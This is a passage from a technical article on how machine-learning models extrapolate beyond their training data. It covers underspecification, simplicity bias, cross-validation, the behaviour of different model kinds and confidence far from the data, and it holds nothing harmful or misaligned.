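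Their choice was right only because the true function was periodic. When they scored the same predictions as if the polynomial were the true function, the sine-and-cosine network had an error of 99.8%. The table also includes a sparse regression, which builds its function from a few powers of $x$ up to the ninth.

| Model and inputs | Training data | Error inside | Error outside if the sine is true | Error outside if the polynomial is true |
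|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, sine and cosine | Sine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Network, raw $x$ | Sine | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network, raw $x$ | Polynomial | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| Sparse regression, powers of $x$ | Sine | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| Sparse regression, powers of $x$ | Polynomial | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

Outside the training range, the regression on powers of $x$ is perfect if the polynomial generated the data and useless if the sine did. The raw network follows neither function there, because its activation function makes its output level off. Training it on data from one function instead of the other barely changes its output.

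The data had no noise, so in principle they identified the function, as the paper says. The bound on tests therefore does not explain these failures. They seem to have happened because the raw network's error inside the range, 0.3%, was about as large as the difference between the two candidates, so its fit favoured neither. The bound does matter when data are noisy. If each of the 128 values had carried noise of 0.2, no rule could have guaranteed the right choice between the sine and the polynomial more than about 52% of the time.

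### Underspecification

Much the same problem arises in ordinary machine learning, where nobody has constructed a rival function on purpose. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave it its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The procedure returns one of these more or less arbitrarily, even if another would have worked much better on data from outside that distribution.

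Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for an average of $D$ days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, $\beta$ could be 0.3 with $D$ at 10 days, or 1.2 with $D$ at one day. The early curves are the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated data from this kind of model, fitted $\beta$ and $D$ by gradient descent, and got forecasts whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting value of $D$, just as the prediction at $x = 4$ depended on the starting value of $c$. The model had the correct form, so the forecasts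 differed only because the early data did not contain enough information to determine $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports an experiment with 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, trained on identical data. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the standard ImageNet validation set, their accuracy was 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 points. Their scores varied much more on images with added blur, pixelation and similar damage, and on some of these tests the variation was orders of magnitude larger than on the standard one. Larger models pretrained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern.

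When copies of a model with equal scores fail differently in a new setting, the training data did not determine how the model would behave there. A model can also fail because its training data contained a misleading pattern, such as the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions, but then one would expect every copy to fail in the same way.

Scores within the training range are also a poor guide to which copy to keep. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from gene variants. Each model used a different selection of variants from groups that were closely correlated. They fitted the models to a mainly British population and tested them on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two populations was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

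In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a pretrained speech model six times on 460 hours of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. All six runs started from the same weights, so the random seed could affect little beyond the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the best run on the audiobooks was the worst of the six.

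Ginjala and colleagues also measured how much the seed changed the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobooks increased this variation by a factor of 1.37, and training three times as long on the 460 hours didn't reduce it. The variation fell, but did not disappear, when they added harder and more varied recordings to reach 960 hours. One would expect this if data help only where the candidate models differ, but the experiment could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

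These new test sets are out-of-distribution, but it is hard to say whether they are outside the training range. Rowan gives a clearer example with a single input. For each of three sizes of training region, Rowan trained ten networks with different random starting weights on noise-free data from the same function. The ten curves agreed within each region and tended to separate beyond it. When the training region was larger, they separated farther out. Rowan concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model to be right outside the region, because its prediction there is not uniquely defined.

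### When the best fit is unique

A model with only one best fit can still extrapolate badly. Rowan calls the parameters of such a model identifiable, and argues that identifiability is necessary for reliable extrapolation but not sufficient. Rowan's example is a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic function. There is exactly one best line, and it is wrong both inside and outside the training range. For $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3, the best line is the constant 3, which at $x = 4$ is 13 too low.

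A wrong model can also fit well enough that its user does not notice the problem, as an example from Aguilar and colleagues shows. The functions $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ are close between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. They are equal at both ends, and in the middle their values are 2.25 and 2. At $x = 10$, they are 100 and 262,144. The researchers took 150 noisy values of $x^2$ from this interval and fitted an exponential curve by linear regression on the logarithm of $y$, which has a unique solution. The curve's error was 3.2% inside the interval and more than 9,999% between 2 and 10. A power law, which also has a unique best fit, had an error of 1.0% inside and 3.2% outside. Comparing the two fits would have favoured the power law here, but an engineer who had considered only exponentials would have seen a unique solution with a small error and no sign that it was wrong.

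A tie-breaking rule can also make the solution unique. D'Amour and colleagues analysed networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and whose second layer uses the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. This rule leaves only one solution for a given first layer, but the solution still depends on the arbitrary choice of that layer. Two networks with different first layers had nearly equal error on the training distribution, yet a small shift of the inputs could triple the error of one and barely affect the other. The researchers chose that shift to hurt one particular network, so this is a worst case rather than a typical one.

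Under Rowan's stricter condition, a model generalizes only if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true process and the data identify that setting. This seems right as a requirement for accuracy at any distance, but it is too strong over short distances. The ninth-degree polynomial is not a sine, but it is still within about 0.02 of it at $x = 3.5$, a little past the boundary at $\pi$. Rowan's definition of generalization partly allows for this because it specifies a tolerance and a limited region of interest.

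### Smooth and simple functions

Many people who see the family $g_c$ first think $x^2$ is obviously the right answer, because the other members seem contrived. A learning method that prefers smooth or simple functions might solve the problem.

Smoothness alone is not enough to determine a function outside the training range. The sine and its polynomial are both infinitely differentiable, and both have short formulas, but the difference between them grows from 0.0016 inside the training range to about 230 outside. No smoothness assumption that both satisfy can show which is correct. Smoothness limits how quickly a function can change, so it helps much more in a gap between data points than far from all of them.

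Simplicity is a more promising basis for choosing among models that fit the training data. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that it can work. They assume that the measure of complexity is fixed in advance and that the true model is the least complex of all those that fit the training distribution perfectly. If every other such model is more complex by at least some fixed margin, a method that penalises complexity recovers the true model, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Without a fixed margin, the error still shrinks, but more slowly, as long as models almost as simple as the true one are also close to it.

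Ge and colleagues support the assumption with experiments. An image generator trained on circles with four of the eight combinations of background, colour and size also drew the other four correctly. In a simplified version, a small network learned to copy three numbers from input to output near four corners of a cube, and it also copied correctly at the other four. The researchers then trained networks to follow irregular rules, copying at the first four corners but not at the others, and these networks had larger weights. The simplest fit was right in this case because the researchers had made copying the true rule. If one of the irregular rules had been true, the network would still have learned to copy, and its outputs at the other four corners would have been wrong.

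One also has to choose a measure of simplicity. Dakhmouche and Gorji count the bits needed to write down a differential equation that the function satisfies. The sine satisfies $y'' = -y$, while the polynomial satisfies an equation of tenth order, so the sine is probably simpler by their measure. The polynomial would be simpler if one counted additions and multiplications, because computing the sine exactly takes infinitely many.

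In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that recent explanations of deep learning use "simplicity" in a sense that classical learning theory does not support. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, and show that if the class is small enough, training error is a good guide to error on new data from the same distribution. The recent explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the individual function that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this with good predictions, even on new data from the same distribution. Ge and colleagues have a theorem, but it assumes that the truth is the simplest fit, which is the point in dispute.

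A preference for simple functions can also do harm. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points to studies in which it led models to rely on easy but misleading features, and argues that the features a model prefers depend on how much training data it has. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks for which the preference built into ReLU networks is not the best one. Simplicity can still be a good guide, since many physical laws are simple when written in the right variables, and scientists have relied on that with great success. But it is an assumption about the world that does not come from the training data and is not tested against them.

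### Cross-validation and data from just past the boundary

The bound applies to cross-validation as it does to any other rule. Careful practitioners use cross-validation instead of training error to choose models. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, fit each candidate to four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. This is a good defence against overfitting, but all five parts still come from the training range.

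Aguilar and colleagues tested cross-validation on 200 slightly noisy values of the sine between $-\pi$ and 0. The candidates were four linear regressions: on sine and cosine, on powers of $x$ up to the seventh, on powers up to the ninth, and on $x$ alone. Cross-validation picked sine and cosine in 244 of 300 trials (81.3%) and one of the two longer polynomials in the other 56.

The objection has some force, because guessing would have been right only 25% of the time. The data inside the range did contain evidence, and cross-validation recovered much of it. The noise here was too low for the theoretical bound to rule anything out. But the success rate stayed at about 80% when the researchers varied the noise from 0.001 to 1. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) suggests a reason. Standard cross-validation has difficulty separating the best model from one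 that overfits slightly, because the errors of both shrink at a similar rate as the data grow, so some chance of choosing wrongly remains. This mistake matters little inside the training range, where the two models give nearly the same predictions, but it can lead to enormous errors outside it.

A model built on the wrong assumption can even score better inside the range. In another test with a periodic target, Aguilar and colleagues gave one network sine and cosine inputs with the correct frequency and another network inputs whose frequency was 10% too low. The second network had the smaller average error inside the range (0.004 against 0.008), but its error outside the range was about 30 times larger.

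Measurements from a narrow strip just past the boundary are far more informative, because the candidates begin to separate there. Suppose their difference grows by at least $r$ for each unit of distance beyond the boundary. Over a strip of width $\delta$, with measurements spread evenly, the root-mean-square difference is then at least $r\delta/\sqrt{3}$. The best test on $m$ measurements from the strip is right with probability

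$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the root-mean-square difference at the measured points. Take the earlier example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, and let the difference grow by exactly 1 per unit. A hundred measurements inside the training range allowed at most a 60% chance of choosing correctly. A hundred from a strip only 0.2 wide give about 99.8%. If the strip is as narrow as 0.017, though, $d$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$ and the chance is back to 60%.

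In the test with four regressions, Aguilar and colleagues also scored each candidate on 100 points between 0 and $\pi$, just past the training range. This selected sine and cosine in all 300 trials. Because that strip was as wide as the training range, they repeated the test with narrower ones. A strip about 1% as wide as the training range gave the right choice at most 72% of the time, which is worse than cross-validation. At 5%, the rate was 82% with 25 points and 90% with 100, and at 20% it was about 99%. A strip can therefore be fairly thin, but not as thin as the geometry alone would suggest.

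A researcher can imitate this with existing data by fitting the candidates to the inner part of the training range and scoring them on the outer part. That would catch a candidate that fails just outside the fitted range, but not the ninth-degree polynomial, which stays close to the sine all the way to $\pi$. Even with real measurements from past the boundary, a researcher can rank only the candidates that someone has thought to include, and a function that follows the sine to the end of the measured strip and then departs from it would pass the test. In some applications, such as epidemic forecasting, the region past the boundary is the future, so these measurements are impossible to get in time.

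## How different models behave outside their data, and whether they signal it

When the training data don't determine the answer, a model still outputs a number, which depends mainly on the kind of model. For the common kinds, we can work out that number in advance. Suppose again that $y = x^2$, but the training inputs run only from $-1$ to 1, and each model must predict the value at $x = 3$, where the correct answer is 9.

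### ReLU networks

With one input, a ReLU network is a chain of straight segments, and beyond its last corner the final segment goes on forever. In a good fit, this segment has roughly the slope of the curve at the edge of the data, which is 2 at $x = 1$. The prediction to the right of the data is then close to the tangent:

$$1 + 2(x - 1) = 2x - 1$$

This gives 5 at $x = 3$. The shortfall is $(x-1)^2$, which is 4 at $x = 3$ and 81 at $x = 10$. A real network may predict a slightly lower value. If its last segment joins the points on the curve at $x = 0.8$ and $x = 1$, the slope is 1.8 and the prediction at $x = 3$ is 4.6.

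More data from inside the range do not change this straight-line extrapolation. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3 with networks of twelve hidden units, which allow at most twelve corners. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly by moving the corners to better places, but the ends were still straight.

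With several inputs, the same thing happens along every ray, that is, every straight line outward from the origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. Let $v$ be a direction and $t$ the distance travelled along it. Then for any further step $h$,

$$f((t+h)v) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

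where the slope $\beta_v$ depends only on the direction and the training data. The difference between the network's actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The theorem assumes an idealised kind of training, with infinitely many hidden units, random starting weights and infinitely small steps of gradient descent.

A single hidden unit shows why the result holds. At distance $t$ along the ray, a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ receives the input $t(w \cdot v) + b$. Once $t$ is larger than $|b|/|w \cdot v|$, the sign of this input stays fixed, so the unit contributes either nothing or a straight line. An infinitely wide network always has some units that switch beyond distance $t$, but these units must have $|w \cdot v|$ below $|b|/t$, and their share falls roughly as $1/t$.

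The function computed by any finite ReLU network has finitely many corners, so it must eventually become straight, though this could happen very far from the training data. Xu and colleagues found that it happens almost immediately outside the training data. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks there, and $R^2$ was always above 0.99 across various depths and widths.

A ReLU network can therefore predict accurately far from its training data only if the true function is nearly straight along each ray. The networks in these experiments failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they did learn the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has corners but is straight along every ray.

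A ReLU network can be relied on to extrapolate even a linear function only if the training data surround the origin. Suppose the truth is $y = 2x$ and the training inputs lie between 1 and 3. The network can represent both $2x$ and $\max(0, 2x)$, which fit the data perfectly but differ for every negative $x$. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network recovers a linear function of $d$ inputs exactly from as few as $2d$ examples, provided these include $d$ perpendicular directions and their opposites. In a more practical version of the theorem, the network converges to the right function as the data grow, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant or kept some inputs negative, errors outside the data were much larger.

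The last corner may also lie outside the data. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a network of six hidden units on $y = 2x + 1$ for $x$ between 0 and 1.98, after setting the threshold of one unit to 2. That unit gave zero for every training example, so gradient descent never adjusted it. For test inputs above 2, it switched on and added an untrained slope to the prediction, and the test error stayed higher than in a network with all six thresholds inside the range. An ordinary network can therefore have the same problem as the family $g_c$.

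### Smooth activations

A tanh unit rises smoothly from $-1$ to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, so a network of tanh units levels off once every unit has reached a flat part. It usually levels off at a different value from the one at the edge of the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with 64 sigmoid units, which flatten in the same way but run from 0 to 1, on $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3. The curve rose past 9, its value at the edge of the data, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

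The GELU, a standard activation in the transformer networks behind language models, is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is again the normal probability. It is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for very positive ones. The network that Rocha and colleagues trained on $x^2$ nevertheless rose on both sides, because 34 of its 64 units had positive input weights and determined the output for large positive inputs, while the other 30 determined it for large negative inputs. It gave about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and about 1,180 at $x = -200$, where the correct value is 40,000. Of 15 networks with different widths and starting weights, 14 rose on both sides. Between $-6$ and 6, the GELU network was closer to $x^2$ than the ReLU and sigmoid networks were, so a test just past the boundary would have given a misleadingly good impression of how it extrapolates.

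Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. A two-layer network with $x^2$ as its activation extrapolated quadratic functions correctly, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

### Trees, Gaussian processes and tabular foundation models

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average training output in each box. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so the prediction in each one stays constant however far the input is from the data. A tree trained on $x^2$ up to $x = 1$ predicts about 1 at $x = 3$ and the same at $x = 3{,}000$. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add them up, so both are also constant far outside the data.

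Gaussian processes return to a value that the user chose beforehand. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a prior mean $m$ and a kernel $k(x, x')$ that sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The most common kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the distance over which the correlation fades. Given one noise-free training pair $(x_1, y_1)$ and a prior variance of 1, the prediction and its variance are

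$$m + k(x,x_1)(y_1 - m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - k(x,x_1)^2$$

For $m = 0$, $\ell = 1$ and the training pair $(1, 1)$, the prediction at $x = 3$ is 0.135 and the variance is 0.98. The prediction has almost returned to the prior mean, and the uncertainty to its prior level. With more data the formulas are longer, but the same return to the prior happens far from all the training points. Other kernels behave differently, and one that contains the product $x x'$, for example, can continue a straight line indefinitely.

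Tabular foundation models, a newer approach, are transformers that take a whole training table as input and predict the missing outputs in a single pass, without adjusting their weights to the new data. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one of them, these models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. Version 2 of TabPFN outputs a probability for each of many intervals of possible output values, like a histogram (*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, 2026). If the intervals covered only the range of the training outputs, the model could never predict outside that range, just as tree ensembles cannot.

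Newer versions of TabPFN can predict values beyond the training range. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine tabular methods on 100 families of tables built from school mathematics problems, with test answers beyond that range. TabPFN version 2.5 had a median $R^2$ of 0.76, while always guessing the training maximum would have given $-1.67$. No other method had a positive median. But TabPFN gave the exact answer only 7.8% of the time, and in 70 of the 100 families it never did. Tree ensembles gave the exact answer at most 0.2% of the time. TabPFN seems to continue the trend in the table without finding the rule that generated it.

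### Molecules heavier than the training set

Chemists often ask why a model trained on weakly active compounds never predicts a highly active one. In *Why Don’t Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?*, Pat Walters illustrates the problem with molecular weight, which can be calculated exactly. Walters trained three models on 750 molecules with weights below 400, then tested them on 250 others below 400 and on 250 between 500 and 800. The models were LightGBM, which is a boosted-tree method, linear regression, and ChemProp, which is a graph neural network. LightGBM and linear regression both received counts of the small structural fragments in each molecule.

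On the lighter molecules, all three models did reasonably well, with correlations above 0.70 between predicted and true weights. LightGBM and ChemProp predicted weights below 400 for nearly all the heavier ones, and their predictions had no correlation with the true weights. Linear regression predicted higher values, which still had a useful correlation with the true weights.

Linear regression had the right form for this task. A molecule's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, so a weighted sum of fragment counts is close to the true rule. The failure of ChemProp is more surprising, since a network could in principle continue the trend as a straight line. One possible reason lies in how a graph network combines its atoms. If it averages their representations instead of adding them, a molecule twice as large can look much the same as a small one. (Graph networks can extrapolate well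 when their structure matches the calculation they have to learn.)

Walters concludes that a model can only predict values within the range of its training set. This is a sensible warning for chemists who use tree-based models, but it is too general. Linear regression predicted values outside that range in the same experiment, and ReLU networks and TabPFN can do so too.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

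Large networks for images and text often do something else. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions move towards the best constant guess, the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, c)$$

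For squared loss, the constant prediction with the lowest training loss is the average training output, which is 1/3 for $x^2$ with inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the share of each class in the training data.

The researchers tested this on eight data sets, seven of images and one of product reviews. Some test sets had artificial changes such as added noise, and others differed naturally, for example sketches given to a network trained on photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. Its average score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They also measured how far the main network's predictions were from the best constant guess. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the predictions were to that guess,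 and this held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

Some of the networks predicted a mean and a spread, and their predicted spread grew as the inputs became less familiar, as one would expect if the predictions were moving to the best constant guess. The spread would have shrunk under the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs shrink every output towards zero.

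Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Training adapts each layer's weights to the few directions in which the representations of training images vary. Less of the representation of a rotated digit or noisy photograph lies along these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases, which do not depend on the input, dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

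The pattern is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network, as an exception, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. The pattern does fit the experiments on layered battery compounds, where the end-to-end network's predictions stayed close to the energies in its training data.

The drift can also make a network more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a reward for each possible choice, with 1 for the right class, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant guess is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining. A network that drifts to these values will therefore abstain on unfamiliar images, even without training on any.

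This is compatible with the theorem that ReLU networks continue in straight lines, because the two results concern different ways of leaving the data. Suppose a model has learned $y = 5 + 2x_1$ from examples with $x_1$ spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and gives no weight to a second input $x_2$ that was always zero. At (10, 0) it predicts 25. At (0, 10), which is just as far from the origin, it predicts 5, the average training output. The predictions differ because the model's output depends on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$.

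The theorem of Xu and colleagues describes what happens as an input moves outward without limit, whereas a noisy photograph has pixel values in the usual range but in an unusual pattern. Rocha and colleagues add that many large networks have normalization layers, which rescale the signal and keep it from growing, while nothing in a plain regression network with few inputs prevents that growth. They consider drift toward a middling value in some ways the more dangerous failure, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion than one that keeps growing.

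### A plasma simulator and a flow solver

Fusion researchers need fast models of the hot plasma that leaks from a reactor's core and flows along magnetic field lines towards the wall. *Fast Dynamic 1D Simulation of Divertor Plasmas with Neural PDE Surrogates* (Poels, Derks and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to imitate a simulator of this flow. The network computes 2 milliseconds of plasma behaviour in about 0.6 milliseconds, several orders of magnitude faster than the simulator.

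The simulations covered five values of the incoming heat and five concentrations of carbon. To test the surrogate, the team removed every simulation with a chosen heat value or a chosen carbon value, retrained the network, and tested it on simulations that had both. They did this for all 25 combinations. In nine of them, both values lie inside the remaining range, and in the other 16 at least one lies outside it. For comparison, the team also drew a straight line through the nearest available simulations. The table gives mean squared errors on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1. The averages use the team's published results for each combination.

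| Left-out combination | Network | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range (average of 9) | 0.0017 | 0.0076 |
| Outside the range (average of 16) | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Highest heat and most carbon | 0.229 | 0.022 |

Outside the range, the network's average error was about 20 times larger, although each test was only one grid step past the data. Much of the increase comes from a single corner, where the straight line was more than ten times as accurate as the network. Without that corner, the two methods are about equal outside the range. The straight line was more accurate in five of the 16 cases, four of them at the highest heat. The comparison slightly favours the straight line, because Poels and colleagues let it use some simulations that the network did not have. Even so, a user who had seen only the results inside the range, where the network was always better, would have chosen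 the wrong method for the hottest plasmas.

A hybrid of a conventional solver and a network can also lose accuracy outside its training data. *Multi-level neural networks for PDEs with uncertain parameters* (van Halder, Sanderse and Koren, 2020) combines a conventional solver on a coarse grid with networks trained to add the corrections that finer grids would supply. One test used a simple flow equation with a single parameter, the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly the flow carries a substance relative to how strongly diffusion spreads it. The networks were trained on Reynolds numbers from 1 to 100, aiming for an accuracy of one part in a million. Above 100, the errors increased "rather drastically". The solution changes steeply in a thin layer near one end, and this layer gets thinner as the Reynolds number rises, so beyond 100 the networks had to correct layers thinner than any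 in their training data.

### Confidence far from the data

A wrong prediction does less harm if the model also gives some sign that it is unreliable. Most classifiers output a confidence for each class. The last layer computes a score $f_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by larger and larger numbers makes the probability it assigns to one class approach 100%. Ideally, the network would become less confident as inputs move far from its training data.

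The proof uses the fact that, far enough along a ray, every class score is a straight line. The lead of the highest score over the others therefore grows in proportion to distance, and the softmax turns this lead into near-certainty. With two classes whose scores differ by $0.1t$ at distance $t$, the confidence is 52% at $t = 1$, 99.3% at $t = 50$ and 99.995% at $t = 100$. The proof requires that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in the same region, a condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate.

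A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, the temperature. This does not help here, since with a temperature of 10 the same confidence still occurs, only ten times farther away. Rejecting predictions with low confidence does not help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high. Hein and colleagues also proved that a different kind of classifier, the radial basis function network, becomes less confident far from the training data. Each of its scores is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, every score is close to zero and the probabilities approach $1/K$, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean.

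The theorem matters less for images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. This helps explain why Kang and colleagues found that confidence usually falls on unfamiliar images. But Hein and colleagues could still construct noise images that a network classified with high confidence. They reduced the problem by adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give every class the same probability on them. In a stronger version, they searched around each noise image for the nearby image that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained on that one instead. This greatly lowered confidence on noise, and often on unrelated image datasets, while the error on the original task stayed similar.

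### Disagreement and distance as warnings

Many practitioners estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Rowan's ten networks gave some support for this, but the disagreement can be much smaller than the error. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin, then tested it at new distances. The disagreement was only 9% of the error because all the networks continued in straight lines in roughly the same direction.

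Another approach is to issue a warning when an input is far from the training data, either in the raw inputs or in a learned representation. The variance of a Gaussian process works this way. In the formula above, $1 - k(x,x_1)^2$ depends on the training input $x_1$ but not on the output $y_1$, so with fixed settings the variance is the same whatever the training outputs were. The earlier experiments with images and materials showed that distance helps somewhat in predicting errors, but we cannot tell from distance alone whether the training data already determine the answer at a faraway input.

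Rocha and colleagues designed an experiment around this point using the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, whose value depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin. They trained six networks on 1,200 points with $r$ between 1 and 2.2, and tested them with $r$ between 2.2 and 4. The sine repeats whenever $r^2$ increases by $2\pi$, so anyone who knows this can answer some of the distant queries by looking up a training point with the same value. For example, a query at $r = 3$ has $r^2 = 9$, and subtracting $2\pi$ gives about 2.72, which is inside the training range of 1 to 4.84. This method could answer 56.3% of the distant queries, those with $r$ between about 2.70 and 3.33 or between about 3.68 and 4.

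| Distant queries | Ensemble's error | Disagreement as a share of error | Average distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable (56.3%) | 4.43 | 0.23 | 1.16 |
| Not answerable (43.7%) | 4.21 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

The true values stay between $-1$ and 1, so errors above 4 are more than twice the width of that range. The ensemble was overconfident on both groups, since its networks disagreed by only about a quarter of the error. Both warnings, distance from the data and disagreement between the networks, also ranked the groups backwards. The answerable queries were farther from the data on average, because the band just past the boundary is not answerable, and the networks disagreed more about them. In a random pair with one query from each group, the answerable query is farther from the data about 69% of the time.

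A computer search through formulas built from a fixed set of operations found $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, and the formula's error on the answerable queries was around $10^{-16}$. When the researchers removed the sine from the set, the search still ranked one formula clearly above the others, but that formula was wrong. The only sign that it was wrong was its poor fit to the training data, which noisier data might have hidden.

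The training data cover only 0.61 of a period, so they cannot show that the function repeats, and "answerable" means answerable by someone who already assumes that it does. The split is also somewhat artificial, because no query can be answered without assuming periodicity, and anyone who accepts the whole formula can answer them all.

The distance warning did less badly as a guide to the networks' own errors. The networks were wrong nearly everywhere beyond the boundary, slightly more so on the farther group, so a user would have been right to follow the warning and ignore their predictions. The warning failed only as a guide to what a better model could have inferred from the same data. A different measure of distance would have fixed that too. Under a Gaussian process kernel that repeats every $2\pi$ in $x^2 + y^2$, the answerable queries are close to the training data, and the predicted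 uncertainty there is low. But someone has to choose that kernel, and data covering 0.61 of a period give little reason to choose it.

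## Language and image models outside their training range

The training range has clear limits when the input is a single number, but no obvious ones when the input is a paragraph or a photograph. By the hull criterion, nearly every new image lies outside the range. Researchers therefore pick a property they can count or measure, such as the length of a text or the number of objects in a picture, and test values beyond those in the training data. Other tests combine familiar elements in new ways or put a familiar problem into an unusual format.

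A test of a language or image model measures extrapolation only if the researchers know what the training data contained. Companies rarely disclose this for their large models, so the clearest evidence comes from small models that researchers trained themselves.

### Drawing circles and arrows

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained such models on simple 64-by-64-pixel pictures, each labelled with the value of one property, such as the radius of a circle. The models learned to draw a picture that matched a given value. The researchers then asked for values missing from the training data.

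| Property | Training values | Values tested outside | Accuracy on new values inside | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position of a circle | A square reaching 18 pixels from the centre | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels beyond the square | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Angle of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 0° to 44° and 316° to 359° | 100% | 68.0% |
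| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | Not applicable | 52.5% |

All these models were fully accurate on their training values. The figures in the last column are hard to compare because some tests went much farther outside the training range than others. For values outside the range by no more than one sixth of its width, accuracy was 100% for radius, 68% for angle and 30% for position.

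The team trained three copies of the radius model with different random seeds. All three drew correct circles up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 pixels and above, with the largest circles coming out partly square. This limit depended on the training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 drew correct circles from 5 to 18, and one trained on radii from 11 to 26 drew them from 7 to at least 32. Each of these two models was trained only once, but the results suggest that a model works a short way beyond its training range, wherever that range ends.

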